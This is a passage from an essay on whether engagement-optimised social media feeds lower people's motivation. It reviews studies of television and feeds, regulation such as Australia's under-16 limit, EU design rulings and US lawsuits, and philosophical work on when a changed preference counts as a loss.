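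The effect lasted five elections, through 2008. In 2013 it disappeared for Berlusconi's party, but a smaller effect appeared for the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. Early Mediaset viewers had been no more likely to name Berlusconi as someone who had done a lot for Italy, and they did not rate him significantly higher overall, so gratitude or admiration probably doesn't explain their votes.

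Two age groups accounted for the whole effect, and for different reasons. People who were 55 or older in 1985 became attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset introduced news programmes, which favoured Berlusconi. Those who were under 10 had changed in other ways by the time they were adults. For each standard deviation of extra signal:

- they scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth lower in literacy, in tests taken in 2012;
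- they were 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics;
- they were 10 percentage points less likely to belong to a voluntary association.

This is probably the best evidence that commercial entertainment can have lasting effects on a generation. Test scores still differed 27 years later, although children in the other towns had received the same channels within a few years. Interest in politics is fairly close to a preference, and belonging to an association usually takes some effort. The findings also support the worry that experiments on adults miss the people feeds affect most.

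These results are imprecise. The numeracy estimate is 15 points, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 to 30, and the literacy result could more easily be due to chance than the numeracy result. Durante and colleagues found similar results in psychological tests that young Italian men took when called up for military service, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The effect may also depend on what children would otherwise have been doing. Durante and colleagues suggest that entertainment television replaced reading and other more stimulating activities. They cite a Norwegian study in which children with access to entertainment television also did worse in military tests, and an American study that found educational television beneficial. A child may therefore lose much less when an hour on a feed replaces cartoons than when it replaces reading.

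In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), the economist Benjamin Olken studied participation in village life in just over 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains block television signals in some places but not others. For each extra channel they could receive, villagers spent about seven more minutes a day watching television and seven more listening to the radio.

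The average village had 179 groups, including savings clubs, religious study circles and neighbourhood associations. With each extra channel, a village had about 7 per cent fewer groups, and a typical adult took part in about 4 per cent fewer kinds of activity. People did not make up for this by meeting informally, and they said they trusted others less. Olken checked the result against national surveys from before and after private channels spread across rural Indonesia in the 1990s. In those surveys, each new channel reduced the chance that a person took part in any organisation by 2.4 percentage points.

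The drop in participation seems to have done little harm. Each of the Javanese villages was building a road at the time. Where television reception was better, fewer people went to the planning meetings, but just as many spoke at them and no more money was stolen from the project. Perhaps the villagers who stayed home were those who would have said little anyway.

Most of the extra time people spent on television also came from something other than meetings. An extra 14 minutes a day comes to about 21 hours over three months, a period in which the average adult went to 11 meetings. A fall of 4 per cent would mean missing less than half of one meeting. People probably did some of the extra listening while doing other things.

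Olken measured how villagers used their time, not what they preferred. They may have liked the meetings as much as ever but liked the new programmes more, in which case they would return if the programmes got worse. If they had stopped enjoying meetings, or if the groups had closed and nobody wanted the trouble of restarting them, they would stay at home. The fall in trust suggests that more than their use of time had changed, but trust is largely a belief about other people rather than a preference.

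### Are young people becoming less persistent?

Feeds have spread so quickly and widely that few comparisons of this kind exist, so people who think feeds have already changed a generation usually point to trends. The trend most relevant to motivation is in conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes being organised, reliable and persistent.

In 2025 the journalist John Burn-Murdoch reported in the *Financial Times* that conscientiousness had fallen sharply among young Americans. He used data from the Understanding America Study, an internet panel run by the University of Southern California. According to the article, which Renn quotes in *Collapsing Conscientiousness*, people in their twenties and thirties described themselves more often as easily distracted and careless, and less often as tenacious. The Institute for Family Studies, an American research organisation, called the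 decline dramatic.

Critics who looked up the figures thought the fall was small. *No, Conscientiousness Hasn't Collapsed Among Young People in Recent Years* reports that the average score among people aged 39 and under fell from 35.51 in 2015–17 to 33.26 in the period from 2023, on a scale from 9 to 45. If the scale consists of nine questions answered from 1 to 5, as its range suggests, the 2.25-point fall is equivalent to each person answering about two questions one step lower than before. Reason (2025), an American magazine, also thought the drop was small, and complained that Burn-Murdoch had blamed technology without offering even a correlation.

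Whether a fall of 2.25 points is small depends on how much people's scores vary. Assuming a standard deviation of about 6 points, which would be typical for a questionnaire like this, the fall is nearly 0.4 standard deviations. The average young person in the later period would then have scored higher than about 35% of young people in the earlier one. That would be a large change for a personality trait in less than a decade.

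A fall in conscientiousness of nearly 0.4 standard deviations would also be hard to explain by feeds alone, if the experiments are any guide. The six-month experiment with alternative feeds changed hostility between political parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Nobody has measured the effect of feeds on conscientiousness, but if it were the same size, people would have to pass on 92 per cent of every change to each other to produce that fall. Feeds might have a much larger effect over ten years than over six months, or on teenagers than on adults. Otherwise, they could explain most of the decline only if people copied each other to an extraordinary degree.

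The pandemic is another possible cause. *Differential personality change earlier and later in the coronavirus pandemic* (2022), by Angelina Sutin and colleagues, compared the personalities of 7,109 people in the same panel before and during the pandemic. Older adults hardly changed, according to Science News' *The pandemic may be stunting young adults' personality development*. The psychologist Wiebke Bleidorn, who was not involved in the study, thought it made sense for age to matter, because more happens to people in adolescence and early adulthood, and someone who misses the last year of school can't get it back. But the age pattern fits both explanations, since young people also use feeds more. Scores were still low after 2023, when most restrictions had ended, so either something besides lockdowns was responsible or the lockdowns had lasting effects.

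It is also possible that few people changed. The panel has added new members, and those aged 39 and under in 2023 were not all the same people as in 2015. People usually become more conscientious through their twenties and thirties, so if the newer members were younger, the average would fall even if nobody's personality had changed. The scores are also self-reported, and after years of articles about shrinking attention spans, people who are no more distractible than before may be more willing to admit that they are easily distracted.

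### Test scores, reading and friends

Other measures rely less on people's opinions of themselves. Between 2018 and 2022, average scores in rich countries on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, fell by about 15 points in mathematics and 10 in reading. Schools closed during the pandemic, but reading scores had begun to slip before it. In the American Time Use Survey, the share of people who read for pleasure on a given day fell from about 28 per cent in 2004 to 16 per cent in 2023. The time Americans spent with friends fell from about an hour a day in 2003 to a little over half an hour in 2019, and lockdowns then cut it further.

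Each of these measures skill or behaviour rather than preference. Pupils gain nothing from doing well on PISA, so lower scores may mean that they know less or tried less hard. A person who reads fewer books may be listening to podcasts on the same subjects. The Italian research makes it plausible that entertainment lowered some children's scores, but it can't show how much of the recent fall came from feeds rather than from school closures, changes in teaching or changes in who takes the test.

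Copying could matter most for the decline in time with friends, because people can't meet friends who stay home. If c is high for any activity, it should be high for this one. Someone who stays in may want company as much as ever but have nobody to go out with, so time with friends could fall a lot even if what people want has changed little or not at all. Friends may also be playing a game together online, which a survey of who was in the room does not record as time together.

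Adults' impressions of the young are much weaker evidence than any of these figures. In *Kids These Days* (2019), the psychologists John Protzko and Jonathan Schooler asked American adults how today's children compare with those of the past. Many thought children had got worse, especially at things the adult was good at. Well-read adults were more likely to think that children no longer enjoy reading, and intelligent adults were more likely to think that children are becoming less intelligent. Average scores on intelligence tests in fact rose for most of the twentieth century. Protzko and Schooler propose that people assume the children they grew up with were much like the adults they themselves have become.

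If every generation makes this mistake, a teacher's feeling that pupils have stopped trying is little evidence about the effects of feeds. But the mistake can't explain declines recorded in test scores or time diaries. It also doesn't easily explain the conscientiousness figures, because those come from young people describing themselves.

### Are countries moving in the same direction?

Almost all of these trends come from the United States and other rich countries, but the fourth step concerns most of the world. The closest thing to a worldwide measurement of preferences is the Global Preference Survey, for which economists questioned about 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012. It covered patience, willingness to take risks, trust, altruism and readiness to return favours or punish unfairness. These preferences varied considerably between countries, but they varied more among people within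 the same country.

The survey can't show whether people have changed, because it measured them only once, in 2012. It also has no question about readiness to make an effort, and the closest trait it measured is patience. But it could serve as a baseline, because it was done before TikTok existed and before most people in poorer countries had a smartphone. If researchers repeated it with an added question about effort, they could see whether patience had fallen since 2012, and whether it had fallen most where people adopted feeds fastest.

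*Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) reports on a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who used survey answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For 40 questions about values, such as whether divorce is justifiable, they calculated how widely countries' average answers were spread at each point in time. The spread widened for 27 of the 40 questions, though it should have narrowed if television, films and the internet were making the world more alike.

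Countries diverged most on questions of tolerance and obedience, mainly because rich Western countries moved away from the rest. In Australia, the share of people who thought obedience was an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49. But neighbouring countries became more alike.

Between 2000 and 2020, wealth per person increased by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada, but the importance people placed on a work ethic in children fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. If a common technology was weakening respect for hard work everywhere, its effect was too weak to prevent the rise in Hong Kong. But this compares only two places, and parents can think hard work is important for a child without working hard themselves.

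The wider finding counts against the fourth step less than it first appears, because Jackson and Medvedev measured how far apart countries are, not which way they are all moving. If 60 per cent of people in one country and 50 per cent in another are willing to take on something difficult, and ten years later the figures are 50 and 30, the countries have diverged but both have become less motivated. Most of the divergence also came in the earlier surveys, and it slowed in the later ones, when social media was spreading. So the study does not show that feeds are driving countries apart, only that decades of shared films, television and internet did not make their values the same.

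People in different countries can also see different things on the same app. Jackson and Medvedev note that viewers often prefer programmes from their own country or region, and that there is no clear evidence that foreign programmes lead them to adopt foreign values. Evidence from Brazil fits this pattern, since soap operas set in familiar places affected births but imported programmes did not. A recommender system that learns what each user responds to will presumably show Brazilians mostly Brazilian clips and Indonesians mostly Indonesian ones. If people take their values from what they watch, the same software could then move different countries' values in different directions.

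Feeds take up people's time everywhere. If they push most countries in the same direction, they are more likely to do it through the hours they take up than through the values they show. The effect would still vary from place to place, because it depends on what people give up. Americans who spend an evening on their phones have often given up television, while people in a Javanese village might have given up a savings club meeting.

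## What could slow or reverse the change

The argument's fifth step requires several possible corrections to fail at once. Users could cut down, run out of spare hours, move to better products or come to disapprove of heavy use. Legislators and courts could restrict feeds, and companies could redesign them. Most of these corrections start only when somebody dislikes the situation, so they may not work if the problem is that people have come to like it.

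### Cutting down and running out of hours

Self-control works fastest, because someone who regrets watching two hours of videos last night can set a limit this morning. In the 2020 experiment on American adults, a tool for setting limits cut use by about a sixth. But self-control helps only people who watch more than they want to. It is weakest in the cases described in the first step, where viewers' preferences have changed and they don't regret the time they spend watching.

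Leaving a platform also works badly for one person alone. Many students would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together, but wanted to be paid to leave by themselves. *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6* calls for "group defense" as well as personal defence, but its only concrete proposal for group defence is a different way of ranking posts.

A day has 24 hours, so time on feeds must eventually stop growing, even if nobody tries to cut down. It may already have stopped in many countries. Surveys of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries, reported by the *Financial Times* in October 2025, showed that daily time on social media peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10 per cent, to two hours and 20 minutes, by the end of 2024. The fall was steepest among young people, but use was still rising in North America.

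Those figures rely on people's own estimates, and they predate feeds of AI-generated video. Two hours and 20 minutes is about a seventh of the waking day. Saturation stops the total from rising, but doesn't lower it or limit how much each hour affects the viewer.

### Better products

If a feed leaves its users worse off, a rival could offer them something better. Competition can work quickly. For example, OpenAI announced the closure of its video app Sora about six months after launching it. But companies funded by advertising compete for users' time, and a rival can win more of it by making its product either more useful or more compulsive.

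Suppose a user spends h hours a month on an app, and a share d of users quit each month. The average user then stays for 1/d months, and the company can sell advertising against

h / d

hours in total. At 30 hours a month and a quitting rate of 5 per cent, that is 600 hours. If the company makes its feed less compulsive and use falls by 30 per cent, to 21 hours a month, it breaks even only if the quitting rate falls to 3.5 per cent. A company that charges a flat subscription gains from any fall in quitting, however few hours its customers watch. *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6* accordingly wants economists to compare the two business models. Subscriptions are no guarantee of restraint, since people who hardly use a service tend to cancel it.

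A new network also starts without the user's friends on it. A commenter on the essay doubted that people would move to a new network until it had enough "weight and 'cool'", and thought governments and existing companies were also unlikely to fix the problem. The essay's author, Pasha Kamyshev, agreed about governments but thought companies might change their feeds without admitting fault, or new platforms might replace them.

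### Australia's minimum age

A law can make everyone change at once, which individuals and rival companies find it hard to do themselves. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms that meet certain legal conditions to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, with no penalty for children or parents. In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator thought that ten platforms met the conditions, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Other companies have since said their services do too.

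The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before the law took effect and again about three months after.

| Survey answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child agrees that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
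| Child agrees that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. Children can watch some platforms without logging in, and on YouTube the share with accounts fell by ten percentage points with no significant fall in use. Logging out might weaken a feed's influence because the recommender system has less history to use, but the survey did not measure this.

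Weak enforcement explains much of the result. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50 per cent). Another 18 per cent said the platform had estimated their age wrongly.

Children also sent messages and played online games more often than before, and more of them used Pinterest, which the restrictions did not cover. Most reported little or no change in what they did offline, but few children were spending much less time on social media, so the law has so far freed little time for activities such as football.

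The regulator had no comparison group, since the law covered every child in the survey. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to solve this by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be alike except that the law applies only to the younger one, so if the law works, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. Among 408 adolescents, the researchers found no clear jump in daily use or time spent after three months.

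Their study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers chose a sample size that would probably detect a jump of 45 percentage points in daily use, which is far more than the effect of most laws. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. This pattern would be consistent with the law having some effect, but the groups were small and differed in age.

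Enforcement has since become tougher. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has removed 1.5 million accounts, half of them since July, according to HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year*. Parliament has doubled the maximum fine, and the regulator is investigating Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The three-month figures may therefore understate the law's eventual effect. Australia's highest court could also strike down the law. It heard two constitutional challenges in November, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*.

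Corrective policies can spread between countries, as products can. Other governments began planning similar measures before results were available. Barnes and colleagues note that Britain announced a similar plan in June 2026, that the French National Assembly has passed a bill with a minimum age of 15, and that Spain, Denmark, Malaysia and others are considering one.

### Whether norms are moving

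Norms may matter more than fines in the long run. If people copy each other, copying would magnify a recovery in effort just as it would magnify a small loss. For example, a fifteen-year-old misses less by leaving Snapchat if three friends are already off it.

In the Australian survey, the share of children who believed that most of their peers used social media fell by 11 percentage points, while the share who used the restricted platforms fell by only four. The change in belief may just reflect months of news about the law, in which case it could reverse once children notice that their peers still use the platforms. Or children's behaviour may change later to match their beliefs. The regulator's further surveys, planned over two years, should help show which is happening.

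Australian politicians defend the law partly on these grounds. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, told CBS News that children would get round it, but less than if there were no "community standard" (*Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*). A federal minister compared it to the minimum drinking age, which not everyone obeys either (Reuters, *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*).

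A norm can also make behaviour less visible. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23 to 33 per cent, and it is harder for parents to respond to use they do not know about.

### Europe and the American courts

The European Union is targeting design features rather than users' ages. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, February 2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender system. The Commission made similar demands of Facebook and Instagram in July, according to *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026).

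In November the European Commission went further and told TikTok to redesign its main feed, which it said could draw users into loops of harmful videos. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". The findings are preliminary, but if the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A fine would make an engagement-maximising feed more expensive to run, which few other remedies do.

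The Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would require companies to let people switch off features such as autoplay, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Several members of the European Parliament object that users would have to turn these features off themselves. The Socialist group wants companies to leave them off unless a user asks for them, and to make non-personalised recommendations the default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. This is a good objection, because using an off switch takes self-control, and people with little of it would gain most from a better default. Neither Parliament nor the member states have taken a position on the proposal yet, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness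 Act* (2026).

American courts act only after somebody claims to have suffered harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that by the end of October a second trial was due to go ahead against Snap alone, because the other companies had settled. One of the two plaintiffs in that trial was 18 and said she had started using YouTube at three, about 15 years before jury selection. About 9,800 cases are pending, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

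Meta's August settlement with US states will probably change more people's use of its platforms than any verdict. Under the terms reported in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also offer them a feed without personalised ranking and accept an independent auditor. It will pay about $1.7 billion a year, roughly 1 per cent of its 2024 revenue.

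Under the settlement, the two-hour limit drops to one hour and Meta pays more if its competitors YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. Without their agreement, a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta's chief legal officer said the framework's success depended on the other companies taking similar steps.

Nobody has yet published data on how the European or American measures affect use. Both also address depression, anxiety and eating disorders, which a doctor can diagnose. A young man who has lost interest in learning a trade has no illness and would struggle to persuade a jury that he had been injured, so courts may never hear a claim about lost motivation.

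### Changing what feeds maximise

Companies could also keep the feed and change its goal. Engineers and researchers have tried several versions, with very different costs.

| Change | How far it has got | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Available as an option on several large platforms | About a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram, in the 2020 election experiment |
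| Fewer viral videos | Facebook introduced it in late 2017 | About 5 per cent less time, or 50 million hours a day |
| Five alternative rankings | Six-month experiment on desktop computers | 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 19 more on X |
| Ranking by what users say they want | Researchers tested it on X users' posts; YouTube and Facebook use survey answers as one signal among many | Unknown |
| Penalty on induced preference shifts | Simulation only | Almost 30 per cent less |

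Companies have mainly adopted changes that barely reduce the time users spend on their platforms, or have made the more disruptive ones optional. Since 2023, EU law has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, but users have to choose it. The experiments with feed rankings suggest that a feed can become less hostile with almost no loss of time spent. Nobody has shown that a company can protect users' motivation with as little loss, because nobody has built a ranking for that purpose.

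Asking users what they value has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts on X by users' stated wishes, the posts shown were less angry, but fewer came from political opponents. Users who have spent ten years on a feed will also answer with the preferences they have now, so if the feed has changed those preferences, ranking by them will preserve the change. Penalising preference shifts avoids this in principle, but the company must first estimate what users would have wanted without the feed's influence.

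*AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6* instead proposes giving up optimisation. It recommends a "contractual" ranking over any with an "optimization nature". "Contractual" presumably means that the ranking follows fixed rules that users have agreed to. A chronological feed of accounts that the user follows would be one example. Such a system has no incentive to change anyone, though people who post on it still compete for attention.

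### The comparison with tobacco

Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950. The US Surgeon General endorsed the finding in 1964, American television and radio stopped carrying cigarette advertisements in 1971, and the tobacco companies reached a large settlement with the states in 1998. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, 21 per cent in 2005 and 12 per cent in 2022. The rate took 40 years to halve, even though smoking kills many smokers and most smokers say they want to quit.

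Governments have moved somewhat faster on feeds. Australia's age limit came 21 years after Facebook opened in 2004, and the first American verdict came a year later. Australia's law took effect only about a year after it passed, while the European Commission took two years to reach a preliminary finding in the case it opened against TikTok in February 2024. Lawyers and legislators can now use the tobacco cases as a model, and worried parents are a powerful lobby.

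However, feeds change faster than cigarettes did, which makes them harder to regulate. A cigarette in 1990 was much like one in 1960, so old rules still fitted. Feeds went from friends' posts to strangers' videos in about a decade, and AI-generated video may change them again before courts have finished deciding cases about autoplay. Broad rules are better suited to such changes than lists of banned features. For example, the EU's requirement that platforms assess and reduce risks could apply to an AI-generated feed that did not exist when legislators wrote the law.

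Restrictions can also push people toward substitutes, some of them more harmful. US doctors began to prescribe fewer opioids after 2012, but many dependent people turned to heroin and then fentanyl, and overdose deaths kept rising. Australian children's extra messaging and gaming is a far milder substitution, and may even be an improvement if they are playing with friends. But a social media law may not cover AI companions. Nor do any of these laws give accountants a reason to keep learning once AI can do the accounts.

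### Cultural antibodies

Societies also defend themselves without passing laws. People learn to distrust chain letters, parents warn children about gambling, and smokers at dinner parties now go outside. Kulveit and colleagues call such defences cultural "antibodies", and argue that AI could change culture faster than these defences can develop. Manners around smoking took decades to change. If AI systems can produce a new kind of compelling content every few months and test it on millions of people the same day, each defence may develop too late to stop the content it was meant for.

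AI can also speed up the defence. For example, Piccardi and colleagues tested a browser extension that used AI to reorder X feeds without the company's help. Someone could use a similar tool to hide whatever they regret watching, and could adjust it the day a new format appeared. But most people use feeds through phone apps, which outsiders can't easily alter. The tool would also help only if people wanted it and its supplier wasn't trying to increase engagement itself.

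Suspicion of AI has grown quickly, too. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, when only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. By comparison, smoking was common for decades before most people thought it dangerous.

People who are wary of the product may still use it, but their opinions have more effect when they vote. A parent who can't put down her own phone can still support a law that applies to everyone's children. In the Australian survey, 68 per cent of parents backed the age limit, and their support held steady even though the law had achieved little by then.

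This protection could weaken with time. Most of today's parents grew up before smartphones and can compare life with and without them. Today's young people will be the parents and legislators of the 2040s, and if feeds do lower their ambitions, they may see nothing that needs correcting. That would leave perhaps two or three decades for laws and norms to take hold, about as long as the United States took to ban broadcast cigarette advertising after the first strong evidence that smoking was harmful.

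## When a changed preference counts as a loss

If people come to want a passive life and then get one, it isn't obvious what has gone wrong.

Suppose a woman draws birds for field guides. AI takes over her paid work, the government replaces her income, and she keeps drawing in the evenings because she loves it. She tries an app that generates films for her and enjoys them less than drawing. Three years later she has the same pens, the same free evenings and much the same films, but now she prefers the films. She hasn't drawn for a year, and she says she is content.

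The illustrator has lost nothing by her present preferences, since she spends her evenings as she likes, but by the preferences she had three years ago, she has lost what she cared about most. Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon recommender produced the same split between its users' current and starting preferences. It is hard to say which preferences should decide whether she has suffered a loss. Her love of drawing came before her present preferences, but that seems a weak reason to favor it, since what she wanted at six came earlier still.

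### How the change came about

A change in what people want may be bad if it happened in the wrong way. In a 2020 answer to Grimes's question about social media, James Banks compared people whose preferences an algorithm has bent to victims of a scam. The scammer gets the money without threats, by telling a plausible story and perhaps befriending the victim. If the victim later complains, the police may answer that he gave the money freely. Banks thought the police would be partly right, but that the victim had been living in a dream world the scammer had made.

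The comparison fits the illustrator only loosely. A scam victim has a false belief and wants the money back after learning the truth, but the illustrator might learn exactly how the app works and keep watching.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, offers a more exact test. An influence is "covert" if it can explain a person's preference only while the person doesn't know about it. In an example Colburn borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. If they found out about the advertisements, they would either think of their own reasons for eating ice cream or start to feel the desire as an unwelcome craving. Colburn argues that covert influence is bad because it stops people from deciding for themselves what is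 valuable.

Suppose films with birds in them tended to send the illustrator back to her desk, so the app's training led it to show fewer of them. She thinks she has lost interest in birds. If she would disown her new taste on learning the real reason for it, the influence was covert. But if she would say that the films are good anyway, it is harder to claim that the preference isn't hers.

Most users probably already know that companies tune feeds to hold their attention, and they keep watching, so much of a feed's influence may not be covert in Colburn's sense. Ashton and Franklin (2022) say in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a company can manipulate people who know about the manipulation and understand how it works. But they also suggest that manipulation means changing someone's preferences deliberately, and a myopic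 recommender can shift tastes without anyone intending it.

Unawareness alone can't be what is wrong with the illustrator's new preference because, as Colburn points out, people probably form most of their preferences without being aware of it. Nobody asked her permission before giving her a love of birds, for example, which may have come from her grandmother taking her to a marsh every Sunday when she was five.

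### Whether she wants to want it

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what makes someone a person is having wants about their own wants. Lecture notes from Pomona College define his first-order desire as a desire to do something, and his second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order one. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving to understand her patients, without wanting to act on it. If she also wanted the craving to move her to act, she would have what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

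Frankfurt described three drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes the craving didn't move him. The "wanton" never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving.

An unwilling illustrator would watch films every evening and wish that she still wanted to draw. Almost everyone would agree that she had lost something. Many participants in the 2020 experiment on social media use were in a similar position, because they spent more time on the apps than they wanted to.

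The willing illustrator is harder to judge. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he thought of his craving. But he also thought that the addict takes it "of his own free will". The same might once have been true of the illustrator, if she couldn't have stopped wanting to draw but was glad that she wanted to. Frankfurt (2005) later argued that practical norms get their authority from love, which he considered a matter of the will and not of reason. If the illustrator drew because she loved it, she may have lost her reason to draw when she stopped loving it.

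Ashton and Franklin apply these ideas to recommender systems. They call a preference about one's preferences a "meta-preference". Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and would presumably be grateful for a series of recipes that brought this about. Ashton and Franklin therefore object to methods, such as Carroll and colleagues' penalty, that count a shift as harmful whether or not the user welcomes it. They would prefer systems to learn what users want to want, and to ask for consent before showing something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about content.

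Meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary ones. A burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get round the safeguard by changing the meta-preferences first. The illustrator might watch hundreds of films in which the happy characters never make anything, and come to approve of never making anything herself.

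Colburn discusses a similar objection from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did not feel this reluctance. Her reluctance seems more truly her own than her wish to be obedient. People's wishes about their own desires can come from the same upbringing, or the same media feed, as the desires themselves.

### Wants that shrink to fit

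Friedman's obedient wife may also have stopped wanting independence because she had no chance of getting it. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) calls wants that people have adjusted in this way to fit what is available "adaptive preferences". If all that matters is giving people what they want, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm. Yet he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. According to the preface to Elster's book, if wants adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them. The advice to satisfy people's wants would then be useless.

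Nussbaum gives real examples in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*. One, from the economist Amartya Sen, is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a great famine. In it, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, though widows tended to be especially short of food and medical care. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not thought of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Afterwards they were much less content and demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

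The illustrator may have adapted too. Publishers no longer wanted her pictures, and she may have found it easier to decide that birds were dull than to keep drawing them for nobody. In that case, losing her job explains more of the change than the app does, and banning the app might not bring her back to drawing.

Adapting is often sensible, though. As a child Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks most people do well to drop such ambitions. In her view the women in Andhra Pradesh were different because people have a right to clean water but not to stardom. She argues that to tell a harmful adaptation from ordinary growing up, we need an account of which goods matter whether or not people want them. On that view, whether the illustrator has lost something depends on whether making things is one of those goods.

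### Goods that matter even to people who don't want them

The best-known argument that such goods exist is a thought experiment the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students (84 per cent) chose reality when asked. Many philosophers have concluded that a good life must involve more than how it feels from the inside.

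Another explanation is that people dislike leaving the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people mainly valued reality, most should have said yes. But Cosker-Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* that only 13 per cent did when told that their real life was in a maximum security prison, and only half did when told that they were really millionaires in Monaco.

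De Brigard's samples were small, and only 24 people answered the prison version. Respondents may also have thought unplugging meant leaving everyone they knew, which is a good reason to stay plugged in. Still, attachment to the status quo probably explains a fair part of the answers to Nozick's question.

Status quo bias doesn't seem to explain every refusal to enter the experience machine. Weijers asked students to advise a stranger called Boris who had already spent half his life in a machine, so that neither choice was the status quo. About 55 per cent recommended the machine, but Boris had enjoyed himself far more there than in reality. When Cosker-Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people recommended the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers it a severe flaw that participants had no option to say the lives were equally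 good. However, Cosker-Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. The simplest reading is that most people value reality for its own sake but will give it up for enough pleasure.

De Brigard's finding is a reason to put less trust in what the illustrator would have said about her present life three years ago, and in what she says about it now. She would have hated the idea then partly because she was used to drawing, and she is content now partly because she is used to watching.

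Her app also differs from Nozick's machine because she knows she is watching films. If she has lost something valuable, it is skill, or making things that other people can use, rather than contact with reality. Many people admire both, but that doesn't prove a life without them is worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people also value wealth, yet someone who doesn't care about money isn't making a mistake.

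Nussbaum wants governments to secure people's capability to do certain things, but to let them choose whether to do them. By this standard, the illustrator has lost little if she could still go back to drawing. She has lost more if her skill is gone and nobody nearby teaches drawing anymore, even if she never notices.

### What would have happened otherwise

Some illustrators lose interest in birds without an app's influence, so it seems fairer to compare her present life with the one she would have had without the app than with her life three years ago. Ashton and Franklin cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that a recommender has no incentive to manipulate a user if it serves the preferences the user would have had without ever encountering it. The comparison also works for a teenager who has never drawn, and so has no earlier love of drawing to lose.

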